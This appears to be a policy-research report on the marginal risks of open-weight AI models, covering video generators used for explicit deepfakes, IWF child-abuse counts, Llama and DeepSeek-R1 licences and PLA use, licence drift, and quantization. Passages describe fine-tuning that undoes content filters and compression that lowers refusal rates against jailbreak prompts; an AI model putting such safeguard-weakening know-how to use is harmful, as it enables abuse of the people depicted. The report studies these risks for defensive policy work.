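| LTX-Video | 11 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Mochi 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 14 | 0.7 | – | – |

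Wan is often prominent, but whether it leads depends on the measure. On the NSFW forums, it came second to Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, which had more time to accumulate posts because its technical report dates from 2023 and Wan's from 2025. Wan was far ahead among models on Civitai and the archive, and its lead was larger for explicit material. It also accounted for nearly all videos on Civitai, both explicit and non-explicit.

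By contrast, Mochi 1, from the company Genmo, accounted for 14 per cent of the ordinary model hits on Civitai and the archive but less than 1 per cent of the explicit ones. Wan had about three times as many ordinary hits as Mochi and almost 90 times as many explicit ones. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people used both models but overwhelmingly chose Wan for sexual content.

### What a search hit can show

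That reading is less certain than it seems, because Kamachee and colleagues searched for the word "mochi" by itself. Mochi is also a kind of rice cake and a common name for pets, so some of the ordinary hits may have had nothing to do with the video model. If so, the model was less popular than it appears, and its tiny share of explicit hits needs no special explanation. "Wan" and "Cosmos", another model family, are ordinary words too.

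A hit on Reddit is only a post that mentions a model. It might contain a video made with the model, a question about installing it or a complaint that it doesn't work. A post comparing five models could count as a hit for each.

The near-equal shares of Civitai videos have other weaknesses. The comparison covers only four of the ten families, so Wan's 91 and 94 per cent are shares of those four. The researchers also found the explicit videos by searching for three explicit words, but counted the others with an empty search and the site's filter switched on. Many explicit videos may not have matched any of the three words.

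Wan's shares on Reddit imply that it was 2.5 times as prominent on the NSFW forums as on the others, but a footnote in the same study gives a figure of 1.39. Wan was more prominent on the NSFW forums by either figure, but the discrepancy is unexplained, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

These counts don't measure how much of the explicit content is non-consensual. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for explicit content in general indicates its popularity for non-consensual content. They acknowledge that some AI-generated explicit material is cartoon-like, but the explicit videos they saw from these ten families did not seem disproportionately so. The assumption seems reasonable for a rough ranking, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how many deepfakes people made with Wan.

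The study also leaves out videos that people make by animating generated images, which account for a substantial fraction of AI videos online. Someone with an old copy of Stable Diffusion could already make similar videos this way, though more slowly and usually with worse results.

### Why one family dominates

Kamachee and colleagues emphasise training data as the explanation, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best evidence for it. The evidence from video models is much weaker. Alibaba says in one sentence of its technical report that it evaluated and filtered inappropriate content in all of Wan's training data, while Genmo reports no filtering for Mochi. If developers' statements were a good guide, Mochi should have been more popular than Wan for explicit content.

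Alibaba's filter may have been weak, or Genmo may have filtered without saying so. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for details, but only the developers of CogVideoX replied, briefly. None of the ten had reported testing a model for explicit output after harmful fine-tuning, the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity.

Weak filtering could explain why Wan's share was higher for explicit models than for others, but not why Wan also had 91 per cent of the ordinary videos on Civitai. People there evidently preferred Wan for almost everything, which suggests it had some general advantage. Better video quality is an obvious possibility, but the study did not compare the ten families on quality, so it also cannot establish that Wan and Mochi were equally capable.

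Small versions may have helped Wan. Two of the Wan repositories that Kamachee and colleagues list have "14B" and "5B" in their names, which normally means 14 billion and 5 billion parameters. Kamachee and colleagues do not report how many explicit derivatives came from each version or what sizes the rival families offered, so the effect of size is a guess.

There is little sign that licence prohibitions deter users directly. Five of the ten families, including Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, have licences that prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. Wan's and Mochi's do not mention it. Adding up the published shares, the five families with a prohibition received 59 per cent of hits on the NSFW forums and 56 per cent on the others. If the prohibition put people off, the first figure should have been clearly lower. On Civitai and the archive, the families with a prohibition do have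 a smaller share of explicit hits than of ordinary ones, but this is entirely because of Wan, and the difference reverses when Wan is excluded. These counts would not reveal an indirect effect through companies that host models or write software for them.

Tools probably matter a great deal, judging by the history of Stable Diffusion. People did not start making deepfakes of private individuals on a large scale until they had software for personalising the model. Once that software existed for 1.x, anyone considering 2.0 had to weigh the new model against a large collection of add-ons and guides for the old one. Wan had similar support by late 2025, including a third-party copy repackaged for a popular interface. But the tools could be a result of Wan's lead as much as a cause.

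The most plausible explanation is that Wan became popular for general reasons, and people who wanted explicit videos then found little in the model to stop them. Both factors would be necessary. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was well known but lacked explicit content, while an unfiltered model that made poor videos would presumably have attracted few people. The published evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

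### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

Shares of search hits always add up to 100 per cent, so they cannot show whether total abuse increased. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, publishes absolute counts for one especially serious category.

The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Fortune. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gave a slightly earlier count of 3,440 and described the increase as 26,362 per cent. That percentage is correct, but it is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. The absolute numbers are alarming in themselves and more informative.

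Still images appear to have fallen in 2025 while videos surged. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14 per cent on the year before. That implies roughly 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills, and about 4,600 stills in 2025, a fall of about a third if the IWF counted both years in the same way. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025.

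The number of reports containing such material followed a different trend again, rising from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so a few large discoveries can considerably change the annual image total. All of these figures depend on what the IWF's analysts find and what people report to them, and much of the material circulates in private.

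The surge in videos came in the year Alibaba released Wan, but the published counts do not show which models the offenders used. Other open video models were available by then, and closed ones had also improved.

The baseline also includes closed services. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's closed model Grok to make sexualised images without consent, reaching a peak of 7,751 images in an hour, according to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Someone who could get the same image from a website gained little from an open model, at least while the website allowed it.

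### Whether safeguards help while older models remain available

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should filter explicit material from training data, use further training to suppress any remaining ability to produce it, test models after harmful fine-tuning and release them in stages. They accept that enough fine-tuning can teach a filtered model to produce explicit images. Most current methods for suppressing an ability after training are also fragile, though they describe one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit content. They argue that the added effort discourages enough people to make these measures worthwhile, even if misuse remains possible.

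Kamachee and colleagues address the objection that older unfiltered models remain available, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 kept using 1.5. Hawkins and colleagues are more doubtful about filters because they consider local fine-tuning so easy and effective.

The strength of the reply depends on how good the older model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old unfiltered video model gives an abuser a convincing result in 20 per cent of attempts. A new model would do so in 60 per cent without a filter and 30 per cent with one, even after some fine-tuning. The abuser can use whichever model works better, so the unfiltered release adds 40 percentage points and the filtered one adds 10. The filter prevents most of the new harm even though the old model is still available. If the old model already produced convincing results in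 60 per cent of attempts, the filter would prevent nothing.

The argument that a comparable model is already public is therefore strongest when the two models are equivalent, which is less likely when the technology is improving quickly, as video generation was in 2025. A developer who skips the filter because the earlier model had none is assuming that the new model is no better for making sexual deepfakes, an assumption that Flux gives reason to doubt.

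Hardly anyone seems to have restored Stable Diffusion 2.0's ability to produce explicit content, but people had little reason to when 1.5 could already do so. More people might have tried if 2.0 had been the only open image generator, or a much better one, so its case doesn't show how much effort it takes to undo a filter.

Kamachee and colleagues compare friction with measures against online piracy. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined people could still find pirated copies. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no legal substitute and may try harder. But Kamachee and colleagues note that many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill, and some of them would probably give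 up at a fairly small obstacle.

However, those minors rarely have to work around filtered training data themselves, because dozens of apps now produce such images without requiring any technical knowledge. The app's operator chooses the base model and can fine-tune it once for all customers, so a filter raises the operator's costs. The minors face an obstacle only if someone removes the app or the altered model it uses.

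In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned altered models designed to depict real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated requests to take them down. Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 models with the "Celebrity" tag on Civitai at the end of 2024, so the re-uploaded models were perhaps a seventh of what had been available, although people may have kept many others privately.

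## DeepSeek-R1: a permissive licence and a published training method

The counts for video generators gave little evidence that licence bans deter users, and they could not show whether licences matter because of their effect on the companies that host and adapt models. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons through a problem before answering, allows a closer look at both questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, with a technical report on how it had trained the model.

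R1 advanced what open models could do as well as offering better terms. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that it matched OpenAI's closed o1 model in maths, coding and reasoning. OSS Report's *DeepSeek R1*, an unofficial summary, reports that it scored 97.3 per cent on the MATH-500 mathematics test, against 96.4 for o1. DeepSeek also published six distilled models and sold access to R1 for $0.55 per million tokens of new input. Nobody can therefore credit R1's effects to the licence or the documentation alone, and evidence about other models gives a better idea of how much either is likely to matter.

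### What the licences allow

Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. The Llama 2 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, require users to follow an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a version's release must also ask Meta for a separate licence. A company that passes the limit later doesn't need one for that version. Fortune (2023) interpreted the clause as a way to exclude rivals.

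| Model | Banned uses | Very large companies | Training other language models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 | Those in Meta's use policy | Must ask Meta for a licence | Banned, except to improve the same Llama version or its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 4 | Those in Meta's use policy | Must ask Meta for a licence | No ban |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | No special rule | Explicitly allowed |

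The Llama 3 terms, which *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) compares with the later ones, still included the clause on outputs. The clause does not appear in Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License*, *Llama 3.2 Community License* or *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so developers could already train rival models on the outputs of a leading open model six months before R1. R1 added outputs from a model that was much better at reasoning.

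Meta also requires anyone who distributes copies of Llama to include a notice naming the licence, and public products built on Llama 3 to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Under the MIT licence, people who pass on copies only have to keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

Alibaba's Qwen models are closer to R1 than to Llama in this respect. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Qwen and models from Mistral, IBM and Microsoft among the prominent families with open source licences and no restrictions on use. Standard open source licences such as Apache 2.0 also have no rule about training on a model's outputs.

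Meta has since moved in this direction with Muse Glimmer, whose Apache 2.0 licence has no use policy and no clause about large companies. Fortune (2026) describes the release as part of a media campaign in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for American open models to be the best in the world. If Meta wants other companies to adopt its models, it has good reason to remove terms that those companies' lawyers would have to study.

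The wider trend in licensing is less clear. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found that 61.5 per cent of models on Hugging Face had open source licences, while 12.1 per cent had "responsible AI" licences, which restrict use. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with licences allowing any use made up a falling share of downloads, mainly because models with acceptable use policies were gaining share. Most models on Hugging Face have few users, so a small number of popular models with restrictive terms can account for many of the downloads.

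### Llama and the Chinese military

A licence can directly prevent misuse only by people who would obey it or who fear a penalty for breaking it. Llama's licence evidently did not deter six researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In June 2024 they described ChatBIT, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned to answer military questions and help process intelligence.

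Meta's policy prohibits using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or for espionage. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that when asked about ChatBIT, Meta's director of public policy replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. ChatBIT's developers had named Llama as its base in a published paper, which suggests that they were not worried about the consequences.

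It isn't certain which terms applied. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 followed in July. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) mentions Llama 2, but he cites the February paper and says Meta first released Llama for research and non-commercial use. If the researchers used the first version, the agreement they broke may not have been the policy written for Llama 2.

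Cheung describes a simulation in which staff at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used Llama 2 itself to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Their scores for the jamming strategy improved by about 25 to 31 per cent. He calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers".

The cases are good evidence that the licence did not stop military researchers, but they do little to show that Llama helped them much. ChatBIT's developers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The developers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B on measures used for translation and summaries, which are a poor guide to its value to an intelligence officer. Vicuna is also a version of Llama, so the comparison does not show what the researchers could have achieved without Meta's model.

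Nover reports in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta called a single outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. This argument about marginal risk uses the wrong baseline. China's investment doesn't show that these six researchers had another model they could have downloaded and fine-tuned as easily. Meta would have had a stronger case if it had named one.

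Nover also writes that Meta said it took unspecified action against the developers. Pomfret and Pang report only that Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse, so it is doubtful whether it did anything about ChatBIT in particular.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for military work. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) names Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the contractors. Fortune (2024) called the timing slightly awkward. Meta's ban on military use now applied only to some militaries, and it restrained only those willing to ask for permission.

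### After R1

By 2025 the PLA could also use DeepSeek's models. In October the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that the military had requested tools based on them in dozens of procurement documents over six months. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, according to BusinessWorld.

The PLA's researchers had already ignored Llama's terms, so it is hard to attribute their use of DeepSeek to its MIT licence. DeepSeek's models were also newer and stronger than Llama, and they were Chinese. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), linked their popularity to China's pursuit of "algorithmic sovereignty". Cheung had earlier noted complaints from Chinese researchers that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text. The gap between DeepSeek and Qwen is harder to explain by nationality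 or restrictions on use, since both families are Chinese and neither restricts military use. A dozen tenders are too few to support any other explanation with confidence.

The licence could have mattered to private contractors. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA. A private company with foreign customers has more to lose from breaking an American company's licence than a military academy does, so some of these contractors might have hesitated to use Llama, though the procurement records do not show that any did.

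### Enforcement by hosts

Meta still had difficulty enforcing its terms after ChatBIT. In July 2025 RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, described enforcing Llama 3's military ban as a challenge. To enforce its terms, a developer has to learn that someone is breaking them, identify that person and find a court or authority willing to act.

A host can remove the file. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Its staff explained a removal by citing Section 4 of the underlying project's licence, although it is unclear who had asked for the removal. A restrictive licence can therefore give a host a reason to remove a model, at least if the model is shared publicly.

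Hosts don't need that reason, however. Civitai relied on its own rules, not the developers' licences, when it banned models that depict real people. R1's licence would not have stopped a site from doing the same.

### Companies that read licences

Llama's terms affect some companies. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community LicenseGuide* explains that derivatives must carry the original restrictions and state that they come from Llama 2. The security company CrowdStrike reproduces the Llama 3.1 terms in a product's documentation. Companies like these might prefer R1 because it has fewer conditions to check and pass on.

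If more companies host a model, a misuser has more chances of finding one that does not monitor its customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of hosting companies are careless in this way. If four companies host a model, the chance that at least one is careless is:

*1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 per cent*

With 20 companies hosting the model, the chance that at least one is careless is 64 per cent. A permissive licence could therefore help misusers without affecting their own decisions. But if a careless company already hosts an equally capable model, the new hosts give them little extra help.

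The size of this effect for R1 is unknown. Llama's terms already allowed nearly every company to host it, except for the handful affected by the 700-million-user clause. Demand for a new reasoning model would have attracted hosts even under a more restrictive licence. A better test would compare the number of hosts and derivatives before and after a developer changes an existing model's licence without changing the model.

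The right to train on outputs may matter more. A company that wants to publish a smaller model openly has reason to respect a ban on such training, even though a criminal can ignore it. Once the company publishes its model, the criminal can download it too. R1's licence made such training legally simple, but Llama 3.1's licence had already dropped the ban, so the quality of R1's outputs was probably the more important change.

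### How often restrictions disappear

Law-abiding companies can follow a licence restriction only if they know about it. People who publish a derivative model on Hugging Face choose its licence label, and some choose one that omits the original restrictions. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits using them to produce pornography and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement. Gemma derivatives labelled with a different licence most often carry Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have neither condition.

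In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 320,065 links between a model and its derivative. The licence changed in about 48,000 of them (14.98 per cent). They then ordered the 20 most common licences to best fit the direction of the changes, and 84 per cent of changes followed that order.

That order runs only roughly from restrictive to permissive. For example, MIT comes before the Llama 3.3 licence, so a change from MIT to Llama 3.3 would follow the order but add restrictions. The 84 per cent figure is therefore not the share of changes that dropped a restriction.

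The rate could also be much higher than the 15 per cent figure among derivatives of restricted models. Suppose that a fifth of the links began with a restrictive licence. Three-quarters of the derivatives of restricted models would have changed licence if all the changes happened among those links, but only 15 per cent if the changes were spread evenly. We cannot tell from the published totals which is closer to the truth.

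The loss appears much greater when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They judged that 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and an application conflicted with the model's licence. Only 0.4 per cent of applications using models with special machine-learning licences kept that type of licence.

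These figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. Their rules assume that an application must include the model's original terms even if the application's own code has a different licence. The conflict rate was 35.5 per cent under these rules, but 3.2 per cent under an existing European Union system for comparing licences. In the largest group of conflicts, 109,214 cases, applications with permissive licences used models under machine-learning licences. Without that group, the rate under the researchers' rules falls to about 5 per cent.

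Some of those cases may not be breaches. The researchers looked for code that loads a named model, and such code can fetch the model from Hugging Face without including a copy. Whether the code's author must reproduce the model's licence depends on that licence's terms. Even so, someone reading only the application's licence would not learn of the restrictions on the model.

Developers often neglect permissive licences too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text. Of the applications that used a model with complete notices, only 5.75 per cent kept them. They warn that without these documents people may lack the legal rights that the label implies.

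If so many developers neglect a licence condition they could meet by copying a file, few are likely to read the terms closely before choosing between Llama and R1. A large company with a legal department might, so any indirect effect of R1's licence probably came mainly through such companies.

### Publishing the training method

DeepSeek's report on R1 described the training method as well as the model. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results when it tries to solve problems. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual earlier step in which a model learns from example answers. The company says R1-Zero learned to check its own work and produce long chains of reasoning, and calls this the first open research to show that reinforcement learning alone could produce such reasoning.

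DeepSeek trained R1 with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning gave the model a starting point for both reasoning and other tasks. The reinforcement learning was meant to find better ways of reasoning and bring the answers closer to what people prefer. DeepSeek also explained how it trained smaller models on R1's outputs.

Developers can learn from the published method which approach is worth trying, which can save them a great deal of money on failed experiments. Repeating the full process would still be expensive. OSS Report puts R1's training cost at about $294,000, but R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model DeepSeek had already built, and the figure presumably excludes the cost of building it. Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, nobody had to pay to repeat the process just to get a model with R1's abilities.

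The published method therefore probably helped other developers more than misusers. A fraudster who wants a reasoning model can download R1 without knowing how DeepSeek trained it. The method would help someone who wanted to train a different model for a harmful purpose and had the skill and money to do so. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study could afford the reported $294,000. But OpenAI gained little from training gpt-oss further for hacking, so a published method alone probably would not have given such an attacker much in 2025.

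DeepSeek's published training method may add more to misuse indirectly than directly. Other developers could use it to build stronger open models, which misusers could then download. An assessment of R1 on its release date would have missed this effect. It would also be hard to separate from the effect of R1's weights and outputs, since a developer could use them together with the method.

Practical instructions are more likely to help ordinary users directly. DeepSeek warned that R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning, which could make its answers worse, and recommended making every response start with the marker that opens the reasoning. Anyone, including someone with a harmful purpose, can follow this advice without understanding how the model was trained.

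Such instructions often get shorter as people modify a model. Laufer and colleagues found that an original model's page was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30 per cent of derivatives had pages containing phrases such as "automatically generated". People who download a derivative may therefore depend on the original developer's instructions, so good documentation for R1 could also help users of its derivatives.

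## Small and quantized versions: gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary computers

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model, at the 8-bit precision in which it was released, does not fit in the memory of a standard server with eight processors. People who want something like R1 on a smaller machine can quantize it or use one of its distilled models.

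### How quantization works

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 different values. A 4-bit number can take only 16. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe a common way of converting from one to the other:

1. Divide the parameters into small groups, for example of 128.
2. Find the smallest and largest value in each group and divide the range between them into equal steps. With *b* bits there are 2ᵇ − 1 steps.
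3. Round each parameter to the nearest step and store only the number of that step.
4. Store the size of the step and the starting point for each group, so that the inference engine can turn step numbers back into approximate parameters.

Suppose the values in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits give 15 steps of 0.05, so a parameter of 0.12 becomes 0.10, and no parameter moves by more than 0.025. Three bits give only seven steps of about 0.107, and the largest possible error more than doubles.

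Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that quantizing a model needs no retraining and that outsiders often do it with a single command. A compressed version can therefore exist even if the developer doesn't publish one. OpenAI published one anyway. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the later stages of training used 4.25 bits per parameter for more than 90 per cent of the parameters, which presumably let the models adapt to the rounding.

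### How distillation works

Quantization keeps every parameter but makes each one less precise, whereas distillation produces a different model with fewer parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 selected examples of R1's output. During this training, the smaller model predicts R1's reasoning and answer one token at a time, and the training software adjusts that model's parameters to make R1's actual next token more likely.

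The smaller model learns to reason in a similar way to the larger one, but it can store fewer facts and skills. Anyone can quantize it as well.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly:

*number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

At 16 bits per parameter, the 20.9 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b take up 20.9 × 16 ÷ 8 = 41.8 gigabytes (GB). Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The table applies the same rule to other models. The last row uses the trillion parameters that iXBT reported for Mistral's Large 4.

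| Model | Parameters (billions) | At 16 bits (GB) | At 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 41.8 | 10.5 |
| R1's 32B distilled model | About 33 | 66 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 233.6 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 1,342 | 335.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they include the step sizes and keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit version of R1 that Zhao and colleagues tested averages 4.82 bits per parameter, which comes to about 404 GB.

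Memory use also depends on the software. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured 41.8 GB of memory before the model received any input, exactly the figure for 16-bit weights. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a 12.1 GB file for the same model and reports running it on a MacBook Pro and on a gaming graphics card. Someone with a 16 GB card could use the 12.1 GB version but not the 41.8 GB one.

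A model also needs memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the engine doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other overheads, so a 32 GB graphics card has room for a 4-bit model of about 40 billion parameters. With 20,000 tokens, the cache would take about 16 GB, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. For the full R1 at 4 bits, Zhao and colleagues found that leaving room for 32,000 tokens raised the total memory needed to about one and a half times the size of the model file.

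R1 and both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. This makes the models faster but hardly reduces the memory they need, because the next token may need different experts. A user can keep some experts in slower memory and load them when required, but this makes the model considerably slower.

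### What the smaller versions lose

Zhao and colleagues ran the full R1 and its 32-billion-parameter distilled model at different precisions on the same nine tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | R1, 8 bits | R1, 4 bits | Distilled, 16 bits | Distilled, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.5 | 75.4 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.5 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
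| GPQA (advanced science) | 69.6 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| Average of all nine | 83.5 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the full model's average score by less than a point and caused no measurable drop in the distilled model's. Distillation lowered the score by nearly six points, but the 4-bit distilled model needs about a fortieth of the memory of R1's weights as released.

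The smallest distilled versions of R1 lose much more accuracy. On five reasoning tests, Liu and colleagues measured average scores of 74.5 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, 71.9 for the 14-billion one, 63.3 for the 7-billion one and 48.7 for the phone-sized 1.5-billion one.

The losses grow below 4 bits. At 3 bits, the best method Liu and colleagues tried lowered the average score of the 32-billion-parameter model by about 3 points and that of the 1.5-billion model by more than 10. Losses were up to four times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. But a large model at low precision usually does better than a small one at full precision. On programming problems, the 32-billion model at 3 bits scored around 17 points higher than the 7-billion model at 16 bits, though both took up about 14.5 GB.

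Quantization alone could not have made R1 small enough for home computers. The smallest version Zhao and colleagues tested averaged 2.7 bits per weight and still needed 398 GB of memory in total. A standard 2-bit conversion of DeepSeek-V3, a related model of the same size, cut its score in competition maths from 38 per cent to 15 per cent.

### Long tasks at low precision

These tests consist of single questions. An agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, has more chances to go wrong, and the evidence on agents is less consistent. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents at 16 and 4 bits in ten settings and found no detectable difference in final scores, though it argues that these scores do not show damage along the way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found no significant loss of accuracy in 4-bit coding agents, but some solved problems differently and failed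 in different ways. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reviews less favourable results from Dong and others, who found that 4-bit models lost only 1 to 3 per cent on planning and tool use, but 10 to 15 per cent in real-world applications.

When a model is quantized to 3 bits or below, short tests can miss a large loss of ability on long tasks. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) collected results for Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an agent about 50 minutes and 150 tool calls. One 3-bit version scored 96.9 per cent on competition maths, against 97.7 for the original, but completed 63 per cent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. A version at about 2.3 bits completed 32 per cent as many, and versions close to 4 bits completed about 90 per cent as many.

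Kim then proposed a better method, which measures errors only on the tokens the model writes itself, since the rest of an agent's record is largely files and tool output. It also gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most damage. Kim's 3-bit version, a 10.1 GB file, completed 47 tasks and the original completed 44, a difference that chance could easily explain. Kim was testing his own method on one model, with one attempt per task, so the result needs confirmation. Long tasks also need a large cache, which Kim has not yet compressed enough for a 16 GB card.

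If the compression method works as well on other models, it complicates the comparison between an earlier release and a later one. Somebody could compress the earlier model years after its release, and people with small computers could then use it for long tasks without a new model. A developer who publishes a small version today may be adding something that outsiders would soon have made from an existing model. In that case, the small version adds less in the long run, but no less until outsiders make their own.

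### Whether compression weakens refusals

Rounding can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, ordinary answers stayed about as good, but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. However, one 4-bit format for running models locally never changed the refusal rate by more than three points.

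Quantization can make a model's safeguards weaker or stronger. Kaya tested three small models and found that one's rate of compliance with prompts designed to get around its safeguards fell by about 10 points at 4 bits. Another became more likely to continue a harmful answer that somebody else had begun. Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average, so the pattern of rounding seems to matter, and nobody can predict the result from the number of bits. Microsoft and Nvidia warn companies in a joint paper that compression may weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

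The models in these two studies had at most about seven billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The effect on misuse is probably minor in any case, because there are more reliable ways to get a model that doesn't refuse. Accidental weakening matters mostly for people who would have given up after a refusal.

### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the best models of any kind by about 6 to 12 months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning), 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and 12.4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer.

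Epoch cautions that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The longer figure from human votes is consistent with that. Epoch also assumed short texts of 8,000 tokens, which suits a conversation better than a long programming task. The estimate was more than a year old by late 2026. It is also not closely comparable with the four-month lag that Epoch reported in May 2026 for open models of any size, because that figure comes from a different index.

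One practitioner, Osman (2026), expects a longer wait for the most capable open models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, he forecast that a single 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI considered GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Osman's forecast is one person's opinion, but if he is right, people with a gaming computer will wait well over a year for abilities that anyone with a large server already has.

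Epoch's data also help to show what gpt-oss-20b added to the small open models that people could already download. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, Maginative reported that it ran on laptops and rivalled o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model from January 2025, but the comparison with open models is more relevant here. The memory figures below use the actual file size for gpt-oss-20b (12.1 GB) and Epoch's allowance of 0.54 bytes per parameter for the other models.

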